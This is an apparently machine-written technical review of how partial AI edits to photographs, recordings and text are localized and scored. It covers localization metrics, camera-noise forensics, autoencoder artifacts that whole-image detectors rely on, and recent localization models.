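# Detecting partial AI edits in authentic images, recordings and text

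## What a partial edit is and how finding one is measured

A partial edit is a change made with generative AI to one part of an otherwise authentic photograph, recording or text. In September 2026, a post on X included a picture of Natalie Harp, an aide to President Trump, smiling with very long teeth and bare gums. Lead Stories' fact check, *FAKE Image Shows Natalie Harp Smiling With Prominent Teeth And Gums* (2026), compared it with the real photograph and reported that somebody had used AI tools to alter the mouth. In a recording, the edit may be a single word. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "I won the election" changed to "I stole the election". In an essay, the edit is more often a passage. A student might write the argument but have a language model write three of the twelve paragraphs. *Detecting LLM-Generated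 Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of mixed document.

A whole-item detector takes in a complete image, recording or text and returns one score or verdict. This suits items that are entirely AI-made but works poorly for partial edits, because most of what the detector examines is genuine. Zhang and colleagues warn that the genuine portions can lead to a wrong verdict when the edit is small. Even when the detector correctly flags an item, it doesn't show which part was edited. A localizer instead returns a map of the pixels, moments or words it identifies as edited.

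Someone who doubts an item usually wants to know whether anyone changed it, where, and whether the change alters its meaning. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, posted a photograph of himself watching a football game with his father. OpenAI's verification tool found an invisible watermark in it called SynthID, which marks the output of the company's image generators. Khanna said the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the picture for privacy, and he posted a version with those photos blocked out instead. The tool found no watermark in that version, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). AI had changed the original post, but the scene was real and, by Khanna's account, the change covered only the family photos. The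 watermark check showed only that an OpenAI tool had been used on the file.

In the "stole" example, by contrast, a tiny change to the signal completely reverses the meaning. Other edits barely change the pixels. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing a black oven with a similar black oven, where the object is new but the pixel values hardly change. The size of a change in the file is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Whether an edit is harmful depends on disclosure, consent and what the audience was relying on, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector can observe none of these in the waveform. Courts also ask whether the item is what the party offering it claims. A localizer can at best show a person where to look when judging these questions.

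### Replacement and regeneration

Editing tools work in two ways, and the difference decides whether "where?" has a useful answer.

In a replacement, the tool generates new content for a chosen region and inserts it into the original. Everything outside the region stays the same unless someone later resizes or recompresses the file. The edit has a boundary that a reference mask, the map of positions that were actually edited, can follow exactly.

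In a regeneration, the tool takes in the whole item and writes out a new one. Even if only the mouth looks different, every pixel comes from the model, so marking the generated area means marking the whole image, which is correct but unhelpful. A more useful question is where the *content* differs from the original, and answering it requires either the original itself or a judgement about which differences count.

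*TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of about 75,000 images altered by inpainting, which generates new content for a chosen region so that it fits its surroundings. The researchers tested existing software on both spliced and regenerated images. Localizers could find spliced regions but failed on regenerated images. Whole-image detectors sometimes flagged the regenerated images as fake but could not locate the edit. The follow-up benchmark, *TGIF2* (2026), added newer generators and again found that some localizers were reliable on spliced edits but struggled on regenerated ones.

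Audio has the same problem. Many neural speech editors pass the complete recording through a codec, a model that compresses sound into codes and decodes them again, so even the unedited words are reconstructions. Zhang and colleagues say that whether a localizer should flag these words depends on its purpose. It should if someone needs to know which stretches still hold the original signal, but not if they care only about altered words. A similar problem arises in text when a model rewords an entire human draft, leaving no separate machine-written passage to find.

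A picture that Donald Trump posted in September 2026 is an example. Press photographs of Xi Jinping's arrival at Joint Base Andrews show Trump grimacing as a bomber flew over, but in the posted picture he stands straight and salutes. Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, a Danish newspaper report, also notes a missing glove and changes to the aircraft, Xi's appearance and parts of the background. A woman behind Trump has a different face and different clothes. Madsen identifies her as the protocol chief, Monica Crowley, while The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* identifies the figure as Natalie Harp. Small discrepancies across the frame fit regeneration better than a single pasted region. Madsen could not establish who made the changes, but Artuch (2026), in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con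 IA*, a fact check for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, concluded that AI had edited the picture.

Researchers who build test sets must decide which pixels count as edited before they can score a detector. They usually count the whole region that the editor selected. Shang and colleagues object that many pixels inside such a region stay the same, while relighting and colour changes spill outside it. They instead compare the original and edited images pixel by pixel and count a pixel as edited when the difference exceeds a threshold, 0.05 by default. This reflects the actual changes more closely, but the result then depends partly on the threshold. Their smaller model's overlap with the reference is 18.1% when it is trained and scored at 0.05, and 12.0% when it is trained and scored at 0.1.

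They also discard images in which the generator repainted large areas that it should have left unchanged. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (Kumar, Jain and Kainz, 2026) leaves out fully regenerated images too, because the changes cover most of the frame. Both exclusions are reasonable, since these images have no distinct edited region for a localizer to find. But the resulting scores only describe performance on edits with a findable location, and a user with a suspicious file does not know in advance whether it contains one.

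### Three sources of evidence

An edit leaves traces. New material may meet the old at a visible or measurable seam, lack the noise that the camera or microphone left everywhere else, or carry statistical patterns typical of the generator. A major advantage of looking for traces is that nobody has to prepare the file in advance. But traces fade, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to become fewer and subtler as generators improve.

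Detection can also rely on a signal added beforehand. The maker of an AI tool can hide a watermark in its output so that software can later find the AI-made part. A camera maker or publisher can instead mark the original so that the mark breaks wherever someone changes the content, or attach a signed provenance record of the file's source and edits. These methods work only if someone added the signal and it survives being shared online.

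The remaining source of evidence is comparison with an original, which can settle questions that traces leave open. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House posted an arrested lawyer's photograph with tears added when the unaltered version was already public. Most suspicious files, however, come with no original.

The Khanna check used all three. Lead Stories searched for a planted signal with OpenAI's tool, ran the second version through a commercial detector that looks for traces, and stacked the two pictures to compare them. But the family photos are blocked out in the second version, so it cannot show what the blurred area originally contained.

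### Scoring a localizer

With a reference mask in hand, every pixel, audio frame or word falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are edited and marked, false positives (FP) are genuine but marked, false negatives (FN) are edited but missed, and true negatives (TN) are genuine and unmarked. The standard measures follow from the counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of marked positions that are truly edited.
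- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of edited positions that the localizer marked.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of the two is low.
- Intersection over union, or IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the overlap of the marked and true regions divided by their combined area.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of genuine positions that the localizer wrongly flags. For verdicts on complete items, it is the share of genuine items wrongly flagged.

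Take an image of 1,000,000 pixels with a 40,000-pixel edit, and a localizer that marks 60,000 pixels, 30,000 of them correctly. It has 30,000 false positives, 10,000 false negatives and 930,000 true negatives. Here is how it compares with two useless strategies:

| Output | Pixel accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The localizer | 96% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
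| Mark nothing | 96% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark everything | 4% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels classified correctly, does not distinguish the localizer from a blank mask, because the 930,000 easy pixels dominate the score. The field uses F1 and IoU because they leave out true negatives. These scores still need a baseline, and the score expected by chance falls as the edit gets smaller. The benchmark *PromptForge-350k* (2026) reports an F1 of about 15% for random guessing, while tossing a coin for each pixel in the example above would give 7%.

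For a single mask, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank masks in the same order and F1 is never lower. This formula generally doesn't hold for scores averaged over many images. *DINO-FIL* (Freitter, Fischinger and colleagues, 2026), which presents an inpainting localizer, reports an average IoU of 0.71 and an average F1 of 0.77, whereas a single image with an IoU of 0.71 would have an F1 of 0.83. The average F1 is lower because results vary a lot from image to image. The localizer outlines some edits almost perfectly and largely misses others, so the overlap on any one photograph may be far from 71%.

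The score also depends on how results are averaged across images. Suppose a localizer outlines a 40,000-pixel edit perfectly in one image and misses a 400-pixel edit in another. The mean of the two IoUs is 0.50, but pooling the pixels from both images before computing IoU gives 0.99. Averaging per image gives small edits the same weight as large ones, while pooling gives them almost none.

F1 and IoU don't cover genuine images, which have no edited pixels for a prediction to overlap. *GIFTBench* (2026) gives these images no score and checks only how much of their area the localizer marks. A model could have an excellent F1 and still mark an edit in every genuine image, so the false-positive rate has to be measured separately on genuine items.

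Most localizers produce a graded score for each position, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a position counts as edited. Kumar and colleagues show how much this choice affects the results. On 80 test images, their method ranked edited patches above genuine ones nearly as well as a specially trained localizer did (0.903 against 0.912, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At fixed thresholds, its F1 was 0.62, against 0.71 for the trained localizer. Picking the best threshold for each image raised its own F1 to 0.79, but that requires already knowing which patches were edited. The best threshold varied about fortyfold between images, so no single threshold would have suited them all.

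The equal error rate (EER) does not require choosing a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the EER is the error rate at the point where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. Speech researchers often use it, but it does not account for how rare edited frames are. A lower EER is better, unlike with F1.

### Short edits in long items

When an edit is short, much of the difficulty is in turning a map of scores into one verdict on the whole item.

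A 60-second recording contains 3,000 frames of 20 milliseconds. Replacing one word lasting 0.4 seconds changes 20 of them, or 0.67% of the recording. If a very good localizer gives genuine frames a score of 0.05 and replaced frames 0.95, the edited recording averages 0.056, against 0.050 for a genuine one. That difference is too small for any sensible threshold on the average to catch the edit.

The opposite approach is to flag the recording if any single frame looks edited. *Order within Chaos* (2026) does this for images, taking the highest pixel score as the score for the picture. Short edits can then be detected, but a single false alarm is enough to flag a genuine recording. Suppose each genuine frame has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent. The chance that a genuine recording has no false alarms in 3,000 frames is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so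 the rule falsely flags the other 95%. Reducing that to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 300,000 per frame.

One compromise is to call a file altered only when the localizer marks more than a minimum share of it. *MSN* (2025), a detector for regions copied within an image, sets that minimum at 0.2% of the pixels. Applied to the recording, the same rule requires at least seven marked frames, and under the same assumptions it cuts false alarms from 95% of genuine recordings to about 3%. The replaced word can still trigger it, but a replaced speech sound lasting a tenth of a second cannot, because it fills only five frames, even if the localizer marks them all.

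In practice, errors are not independent. Freitter and colleagues' localizer falsely marked 0.32% of pixels across 9,081 genuine images. They ran it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so independent errors would put over 3,000 false pixels in a typical image and leave almost no image clean. Instead, it marked something in only 2.8% of the images, roughly 255, and the false region in those covered around 11% of the frame on average. Because errors cluster, the any-frame rule's real false-alarm rate can be far below 95%. Clustering also makes a minimum size less useful, since a false region covering a tenth of the picture easily exceeds a 0.2% limit. The false-positive rate per item therefore can't be calculated from the rate per pixel or per frame. Measuring it requires running the localizer on genuine items and counting how many it marks.

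Text has the same trade-off at the scale of words. Lu and colleagues find the score of a single token (the word or word piece that a language model handles as one unit) too noisy to use alone, so they average each token's score with those of its neighbours. A wide window makes the score less noisy, but near the edge of a machine-written passage it also includes the human author's words, and a passage much shorter than the window becomes hard to distinguish from the text around it.

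## What an AI edit changes in a photograph, and what whole-image detectors respond to

In many image editors, a step at the end of the process determines whether an edit is a replacement or a regeneration. This step also greatly affects detection, because many whole-image detectors respond mainly to how software processed the whole picture and much less to the content it generated.

### Inpainting step by step

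Most inpainting tools use latent diffusion, a method that generates a compressed code for an image and then converts the code into pixels. The user supplies a photograph x, a mask M that is 1 in the region to change and 0 elsewhere, and usually a short description of the new content. The tool then works in four steps:

1. An encoder E compresses the photograph into a grid of numbers, called a latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, each grid position covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels and holds 4 numbers in place of the block's 192 colour values.
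2. The tool fills a second grid with random noise.
3. A neural network removes the noise little by little. After each pass, the tool overwrites everything outside the mask with the latent of the original photograph, adding as much noise as that stage calls for. *Order within Chaos* writes this as z = M · z_generated + (1 − M) · z_original. The new content therefore forms next to the real surroundings and fits them.
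4. A decoder D converts the finished grid into pixels.

The inpainted image is then x̃ = D(ReverseDiffusion(E(x), M)), where ReverseDiffusion stands for steps 2 and 3.

The mask limits the denoising but not the encoding or decoding. Outside the mask, the finished latent is the same as the original's, but the decoder still has to rebuild those pixels from it. The best it can return there is the autoencoder round trip D(E(x)), not x. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that 43% of the total pixel change in a standard inpainted image lies outside the edited region. In one of their examples, the mask covers only a person's nose, but the area around the eye is distorted too.

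Some tools add a fifth step that copies the original pixels back wherever M is 0, so the output is M · x̃ + (1 − M) · x. Adobe Photoshop does this, and some open tools offer it as an option. The edit is a replacement if the tool takes this step and a regeneration if it doesn't.

### The camera's own noise

The round trip mostly removes fine detail, including sensor noise, part of which identifies the camera. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a sensor respond slightly too strongly or too weakly to light, always by the same fraction. Forensic researchers call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. If a perfect sensor would record x, the camera records roughly x(1 + k) + θ, where k is the fixed pattern and θ is noise that changes from shot to shot.

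To estimate k, an examiner takes a set of photographs from the camera, runs each through a denoising filter and subtracts the smoothed version D_i from the original, leaving a residual R_i. The estimate for each pixel is K = Σ R_i·D_i / Σ D_i², which is the slope of the residual against brightness. To test a new photograph, the examiner correlates its residual with K multiplied by the photograph itself. The usual score is the squared correlation at perfect alignment divided by the average squared correlation when one pattern is shifted against the other. A true match produces a sharp peak at alignment, and examiners have used a fixed threshold for this score, such as 60.

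Because an edit replaces the camera's pattern, the same test can locate the edit. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), an overview of the field, describes comparing the two patterns region by region and treating a patch of low correlation as a sign of manipulation. The method requires no knowledge of the generator, but it does require the camera or a good number of its photographs. It also struggles with small edits, because the pattern is so faint that a reliable match needs many pixels, whereas *SPN-CNN* (2020) points out that finding a small region requires small windows.

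Modern phones make this harder. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, collected 1,200 photographs from 30 recent Google, Samsung and Apple phones. They estimated each phone's pattern from 20 images, tested it on 20 others, and compared phones only with others of the same model and software version. Scores for the right and wrong phones overlapped substantially, most of all on the iPhone 17 Pro Max, because all phones of a model share a component of the pattern. No fixed threshold separated them. Subtracting the average score of the other phones in the group improved attribution, so a signal from the individual sensor probably survives. Using this correction in a case would require several other phones of the same model and software. The evaluation also allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, which the researchers consider too high for forensic work.

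*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports a similar problem in several Galaxy models, where shared diagonal patterns cause false matches. The same patterns can show which parts of a portrait the phone blurred. A missing or unusual noise pattern in one region is therefore evidence of processing, but the phone may have done it when it took the picture.

### Why the round trip smooths this noise

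Training adjusts an autoencoder to reproduce images with a small squared error. Four numbers cannot store the random variation in 192 colour values, so the code keeps shapes, colours and coarse texture. A thousand photographs of the same wall that differ only in their noise would all compress to nearly the same code, and the decoder can return only one picture for each code. The picture with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the thousand, in which the noise cancels out.

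The formal version uses the law of total variance. If z is the code, then:

Var(x) = Var(mean of x given z) + mean of Var(x given z)

The first term is the variation that the code explains, which the decoded image keeps. The second is the variation among photographs that share a code, which includes the noise and is lost in the decoded image. The same argument applies at each spatial frequency, so the decoded image cannot have more power than the original at the fine scales where sensor noise dominates.

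This assumes that the code carries almost no information about the noise and that squared error dominates the training. Newer autoencoders are also trained to produce realistic-looking texture, so the second assumption is only partly true. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore passed unedited photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder. Photographs with more fine detail had larger reconstruction errors (a correlation of 0.94), and the correlation was almost the same for two newer models, SDXL and FLUX.1. The decoder also adds a faint grid of bright spots to the frequency spectra of inpainted images, and some detectors use this grid.

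*Order within Chaos* builds a localizer on a related idea, that generated regions have less pixel-to-pixel variation than photographed ones. But the last step in its formula decodes the entire image, which should smooth the photographed part too. The contrast should therefore be strongest when a tool has pasted the original pixels back.

### The Inpainting Exchange test

A detector that responds to generated content should still flag an inpainted image after the original pixels are restored outside the edited region, or mask. Nebioglu and colleagues test this with a comparison they call Inpainting Exchange. They built 30,000 triplets, each with a real photograph, a standard inpainted version, and a version with the original pixels restored outside the mask. The photographs show faces, streets, indoor scenes and everyday subjects, and the edits come from three Stable Diffusion-era generators.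 The median mask covers about 4% of the image, and about three quarters cover 20% or less. All three versions went through identical JPEG compression so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

Accuracy is measured on equal numbers of real and edited images, so a system that always answers "real" scores 50%. On standard inpainting, the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine scored 91.4% and 92.6% on samples of 1,000 images. With the original background restored, they scored 54.8% and 55.5%. DDA, a research detector designed to avoid shortcuts in its training data, fell from 97.6% to 58.4%, and the detector Corvi2023 fell from 94.2% to 55.4%.

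Almost all of the loss in accuracy came from missed edits. Hive flagged 83% of the standard inpainted images but only 10% of the restored ones, and it still passed about 99% of real photographs. A user who checked only the images Hive flagged would not notice the problem, because 94% of them had still been edited. Ordinary file damage had a much smaller effect, with Hive's accuracy staying at 88% or above and Sightengine's at about 70% or above after blurring, a light spot or JPEG compression.

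Restoring the background could in principle create a new problem for detectors, such as an unfamiliar mixture of two kinds of pixels or a seam between them. To check, the researchers varied the ingredients separately and recorded how often Corvi2023 returned "fake":

| Image | Generated content | Decoded background | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | no | no | 1% |
| Photograph after the round trip only | no | yes | 91% |
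| Inpainted image with the real content put back inside the mask | no | yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainted image | yes | yes | 89% |
| Inpainted image with the original background restored | yes | no | 11% |
| Image from RePaint, an inpainter with no autoencoder | yes | no | 10% |

The detector flags the versions whose background has been decoded. The third and fifth versions both contain a seam but scored 88% and 11%, so the seam does not explain the result either. The detector also flags a genuine photograph with no altered content if AI software has re-encoded it (second row).

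The background mattered 36 to 78 times as much as the generated content for Corvi2023, DDA and the two commercial services. It mattered only about twice as much for B-Free, a detector trained on real images paired with close reconstructions, and SPAI, which analyzes frequency patterns. B-Free and SPAI therefore also respond considerably to the edit itself.

The study also measured how far the background's frequency spectrum moved from the original. The autoencoder round trip alone accounted for 97.3% of the shift, and adding the denoising network brought the total to 98.9%. These percentages describe the change in the image, not the share of a detector's decisions that depend on the autoencoder. The table above gives the evidence about decisions.

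The test resembles what ordinary software produces. When Nebioglu and colleagues ran Photoshop's Generative Fill without any changes, Corvi2023 scored 58.1% on the results, close to its score on the restored images. Training a detector on restored images helped only partly. EfficientNet, a general image-recognition network, reached 95% on standard inpainted images after training on them, but 57% on restored ones. Training on an even mixture of the two raised accuracy on restored images to 68%, but it was only 58% when those images came from a generator absent from training. Ten times as much training data added about 7.5 points.

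### Small edits and large ones

B-Free kept the highest overall accuracy on the restored images, 81.1%, against 97.4% on standard inpainting. The average hides a large difference by size. These are the shares of edited images that it flagged:

| Share of the image edited | Whole image decoded | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
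| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

The restored figure for all masks up to 20% of the image was 56%. The generated regions are identical within each row, so the gap between the columns cannot be explained by small regions being harder to spot.

Nebioglu and colleagues describe B-Free's 51% detection rate on small edits as chance level, which is too harsh. Random guessing that flagged half of the edits would also flag about half of the real photographs, whereas B-Free correctly passed about 98% of them. It misses about half of the small edits, but a flag from it is still informative.

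The same correction applies to the human study, in which 153 people from 10 countries each judged whether 20 images were real or AI-edited. Participants identified 63.8% of the standard inpainted images as edited but only 56.2% of the restored ones, a statistically significant fall (p = 0.002). The paper calls the second figure close to guessing. But participants called only 28.4% of real photographs edited, so they could still tell restored images from real ones to some extent.

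People had often been noticing damage outside the edit. Restoring the background cut their detection rate from 70.6% to 55.1% on face photographs, but barely changed it on indoor scenes without faces, from 57.9% to 57.3%. The decoder had slightly altered faces that nobody meant to edit, and viewers noticed. A human reviewer is therefore not a fully independent check on a detector, since both partly depend on the same side effect.

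*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), a University of Bologna study, seems more encouraging. It tested detectors trained only on fully synthetic images from many generators, using 337,272 edited images and 30,620 real ones. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edited image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. When the edit covered less than 5% of the image, every detector was near chance (0.5). Results were much better above 20%, and at about 65% the best detector, based on the vision model DINOv3, did as well as it does on fully generated images.

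Results also differed between datasets. DINOv3 scored 0.86 on BR-Gen, where the average edit covers 56% of the image. It scored 0.69 on TGIF and 0.52 on the newer images in TGIF2, where most edits are small.

The results of the two studies are consistent once edit size and pipeline are separated. *TGIF2* lists BR-Gen as containing only spliced edits, which leave the original background intact. The detectors still did well on it because most of the picture was new, which matches B-Free's 99% on restored images with large masks. TGIF has mostly small edits, about half of them spliced and half fully regenerated. DINOv3 scored 0.96 and 0.92 on the regenerated images, which came from two generators. Its average on the whole dataset was 0.69, so it must have scored roughly 0.44 on the spliced half. It scored 0.43 on images from Adobe Firefly, which are all spliced. These systems can therefore detect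 a small edit if the entire picture went through the decoder, but can barely detect one that was spliced into the original.

Pandolfini and colleagues also compare masked inpainting (0.71) with what they call full regeneration (0.60). The difference, which seems to support the opposite conclusion, mostly reflects edit size and generator. The full-regeneration group draws heavily on Firefly and FLUX.1, whose edits average 5.5% of the image, while most of the generators in the inpainting group average 56%. The Firefly images also keep their original backgrounds, so they are not fully regenerated.

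The strength of the trace also depends on the generator. FLUX.1 stores 16 numbers per grid position instead of 4, so its round trip loses less detail and leaves a weaker trace. In *TGIF2*, B-Free scored 1.00 on fully regenerated images from two Stable Diffusion models but 0.85 to 0.88 on the same kind of edit made with FLUX.1. Of 17 whole-image detectors, 11 did well on at least one of the older models, and only 4 of those stayed above 0.8 on all three FLUX.1 variants.

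Localizers have the opposite weakness and tend to miss edits in which the whole image was regenerated. The best one in *TGIF2* had an average F1 of 0.89 on spliced edits and 0.02 on regenerated ones, because an edited region stands out against an intact background but not against one that the model has also decoded. A clean result from a whole-image detector is therefore weak evidence against a small pasted edit, the kind a localizer is most likely to find.

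### Edits that circulated online

Laboratory edits come with a known mask and tool. To test detectors on images that people have shared, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *WildAIGC-Bench*, using news reports, fact-checks and social posts to collect 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems: ten visual detectors, six multimodal models specialised in forensics, and eight general-purpose multimodal models. The visual detectors flagged 28% of the AI images on average, and each did worse than its average on eight earlier benchmarks. The strongest detector on those benchmarks fell from 95% to 61% in balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI images equal weight. The general-purpose models averaged 73%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash was the best at 79%.

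The general-purpose models relied partly on evidence around the image, such as text, and on background knowledge. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the text and interface around 126 of the images, the visual detectors' average detection rate rose by 5 points, but the general-purpose models' rate fell by about 13. On 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's watermark, and text about the claim, the general-purpose models' rate fell by 45 points. Kimi-K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire partly on the basis that the sign had survived. Background knowledge of this kind doesn't help with a picture of an unknown shopfront.

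The hardest part of the benchmark pairs 20 edits with the 18 original photographs that people altered to make them. A system gets a pair right only if it flags the edit and accepts the original. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both images. The visual detectors got between 0 and 5 pairs right and averaged 2.5, while random guessing would average 5. Gemini-3.8-Flash was again the best, with 8, and Kimi-K3 got 7.

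The detectors' scores show whether a better threshold could help. B-Free scored the edit higher than its original in 13 of the 20 pairs, although it classified both images correctly in only 4. Three other detectors each scored the edit higher in 14 pairs. A detector guessing at random would do so in 14 or more pairs about 6% of the time, so with ten detectors tested, one or more such results would not be surprising. The scores may contain some information about the edits, but 20 pairs are too few to be sure.

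In one pair, the original photograph shows two vehicles parked outside a shop. According to the newspaper Dazhong News, somebody removed the vehicles from the picture and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems classified both versions correctly. The benchmark cannot show why a system missed a particular edit, because the images had already been shared online and the editing tool is not always known. The cause could be the small size of the edit, a restored background or recompression.

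## Models that outline the edited region of an image

For the shop photograph with the missing vehicles, a useful result would be a mask over the ground where they stood. Localization models try to produce that mask from the file alone. Their scores vary widely, partly because the models are trained differently and partly because researchers disagree about which pixels of an AI-edited image count as edited.

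### From image to mask

A typical localizer resizes the image and divides it into patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A neural network then computes a list of numbers, or features, for each patch. Features from a general-purpose vision model mostly describe what a patch shows, so a localizer also needs features that depend on how a camera or program produced the pixels. *GAP-SAM* (Yan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) lists noise, compression artifacts and boundaries among the traces that earlier localizers use. For example, inserted content may have a different JPEG compression history from its surroundings.

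A mask decoder converts the features into a score between 0 and 1 for each patch or pixel. The software enlarges this map to the size of the image and marks every position that scores above a threshold, often 0.5.

### Training on masks

Most commonly, developers train a network to reproduce the reference masks of edited images. *Detective SAM* (Lek, van Schaik and colleagues, 2026) starts from SAM2, a model that outlines an object when a user points to it. The system measures how the image's features respond to small disturbances and turns that response into a prompt, which replaces the user's pointing. The paper reports an average F1 of 44% across seven benchmarks and an average IoU of 37%, a third higher than the best competing system. Localizers' performance collapsed on edits from the newest tools, but training on 500 new examples restored Detective SAM's performance. This fix requires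 someone to collect edits from the new tool first.

Starting from a segmentation model has a side effect that Yan and colleagues call boundary adhesion. The model learned to outline whole objects, so if someone alters part of a sofa, the predicted mask may spread to all of it. Their own localizer, GAP-SAM, tries to counter this with evidence that has no location:

1. A frozen autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1 reconstructs the input image.
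2. The image encoder of SAM3, the successor to SAM2, computes features for the image, and a frozen copy does the same for the reconstruction.
3. The system averages each set of features over all positions and merges the two averages into one list of 256 numbers. Averaging removes the positions, so this list can describe the processing of the image but cannot point to an object.
4. The list determines a scale γ and a shift β for the image features F, which become F(1 + αγ) + αβ at every position. The weight α starts at zero, so training begins with SAM3's usual behaviour.
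5. SAM3's mask decoder produces the mask from the adjusted features.

Yan and colleagues trained GAP-SAM on about 551,000 images, most of them made with one generator, FLUX.1, which had to follow the edges or depth of the original scene. Its average F1 on five other datasets was 76.1%. The best of the earlier systems after retraining on the same images was TruFor, a localizer from 2023, which averaged about 63%. The often-quoted average of 79.8% also includes GAP-SAM's own dataset, on which it scored 98.3%.

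GAP-SAM's advantage depends heavily on the kind of edit. It scored 92.7% on one outside dataset but 49.8% on UltraEdit, a collection of instruction-based edits, where TruFor scored 49.0%. The F1 and IoU reported for each dataset fit the formula that links the two for a single mask, so these scores probably pool the pixels of all images and mostly reflect large edits.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers made training data by replacing only the masked region of genuine photographs with its autoencoder reconstruction. The altered images match the originals almost perfectly, and a similar approach has helped whole-image detectors, but for localization it did worse than training on the FLUX.1 edits. CoDE, one of the older localizers, averaged 44.6% on the outside datasets after training on the reconstructions and 61.4% after training on the FLUX.1 edits. Inpainting leaves traces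 that depend on the denoising and the surrounding picture, and passing the region through an autoencoder doesn't reproduce them.

### Training on image labels only

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* that training a localizer on masks can make it ignore a trace that many generators share and rely on details specific to one dataset. When an editor decodes the whole picture, the decoder leaves traces outside the mask too, but mask-based training treats those pixels as genuine. Masks are also hard to collect, because many commercial editors work from a written request and don't produce a mask.

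Their system, ReGFLoW, only needs to know whether each training image is genuine or fake:

1. A frozen Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder reconstructs the image I, and the system computes the difference r = |I − D(E(I))|. Content from a latent diffusion model has already been through an autoencoder, so it often leaves a smaller difference than a photograph does.
2. The network combines r with features of the image and gives a score to each cell of a 16 by 16 grid.
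3. A weighted average, in which the highest cells count most, turns the grid into one score ŝ for the image.
4. For each pair of a fake and a genuine image, training reduces log(1 + exp(m − ŝ_fake + ŝ_genuine)). This pushes the fake image's score above the genuine one's by roughly the margin m.

The training data therefore never include the location of an edit. The network has to find cells whose content separates fake images from genuine ones, and those cells become the mask. The table gives the average F1 of ReGFLoW and of the best mask-trained localizer in each test.

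| Test images | ReGFLoW | Best mask-trained localizer |
|---|---|---|
| Partial edits, generator used in training | 49.3% | 75.8% |
| Partial edits, four other generators | 38.6% | 41.7% |
| Partial edits and fully synthetic images, four other generators | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| COCO-GLIDE, a separate dataset of partial edits | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| DOLOS, partially edited faces | 21.1% | 13.4% |

Training on masks still helps a lot when the generator is familiar. The benefit shrinks on new generators and disappears on new datasets, which supports part of Lee and colleagues' argument. But on partial edits from the four other generators, ReGFLoW's IoU was well below the best mask-trained system's (26.8% against 35.8%), so its outlines are rougher. The test masks cover only the intended edit, so any decoder trace that ReGFLoW correctly marks outside that area counts as a mistake.

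These figures can't be compared with GAP-SAM's. TruFor scored 75.8% in Yan and colleagues' comparison on OpenSDI, the main test collection here, and 42.6% in Lee and colleagues' test of partial edits. The two groups trained it on different images and appear to have averaged the scores differently.

Image labels make it easy to add new sources of training images. Lee and colleagues replaced part of the training set with images from a second generator, keeping the total number fixed. When the second generator was FLUX.1, average F1 on the remaining generators rose by 3.8 points.

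### No localization training

Kumar and colleagues do without this training. Their method, TRAIL, uses DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model with 7 billion parameters. TRAIL removes a little fine detail from the image and finds where the model's features change most.

TRAIL makes a copy T(x) of the image x with 20% of its fine detail removed, and runs both versions through DINOv3. For each patch p, it compares the two feature lists f_p from a late layer of the model:

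drift(p) = 1 − cos( f_p(x), f_p(T(x)) )

The drift is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. A filter replaces each value with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and a threshold turns the resulting 28 by 28 map into a mask. No part of the model is trained on edited images, but Kumar and colleagues used 320 edited photographs with known masks to choose the layer, filter and threshold.

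On the 80 test images described earlier, TRAIL ranked edited patches above genuine ones almost as well as Detective SAM did. Ranking patches by the change in raw pixel values worked much less well (0.64, where 0.5 is chance), so the vision model contributes something beyond the size of the disturbance. But when the researchers ran TRAIL on the *unedited* photographs and scored it with the same masks, it still reached 0.70, so part of its score comes from the kind of object that people tend to edit.

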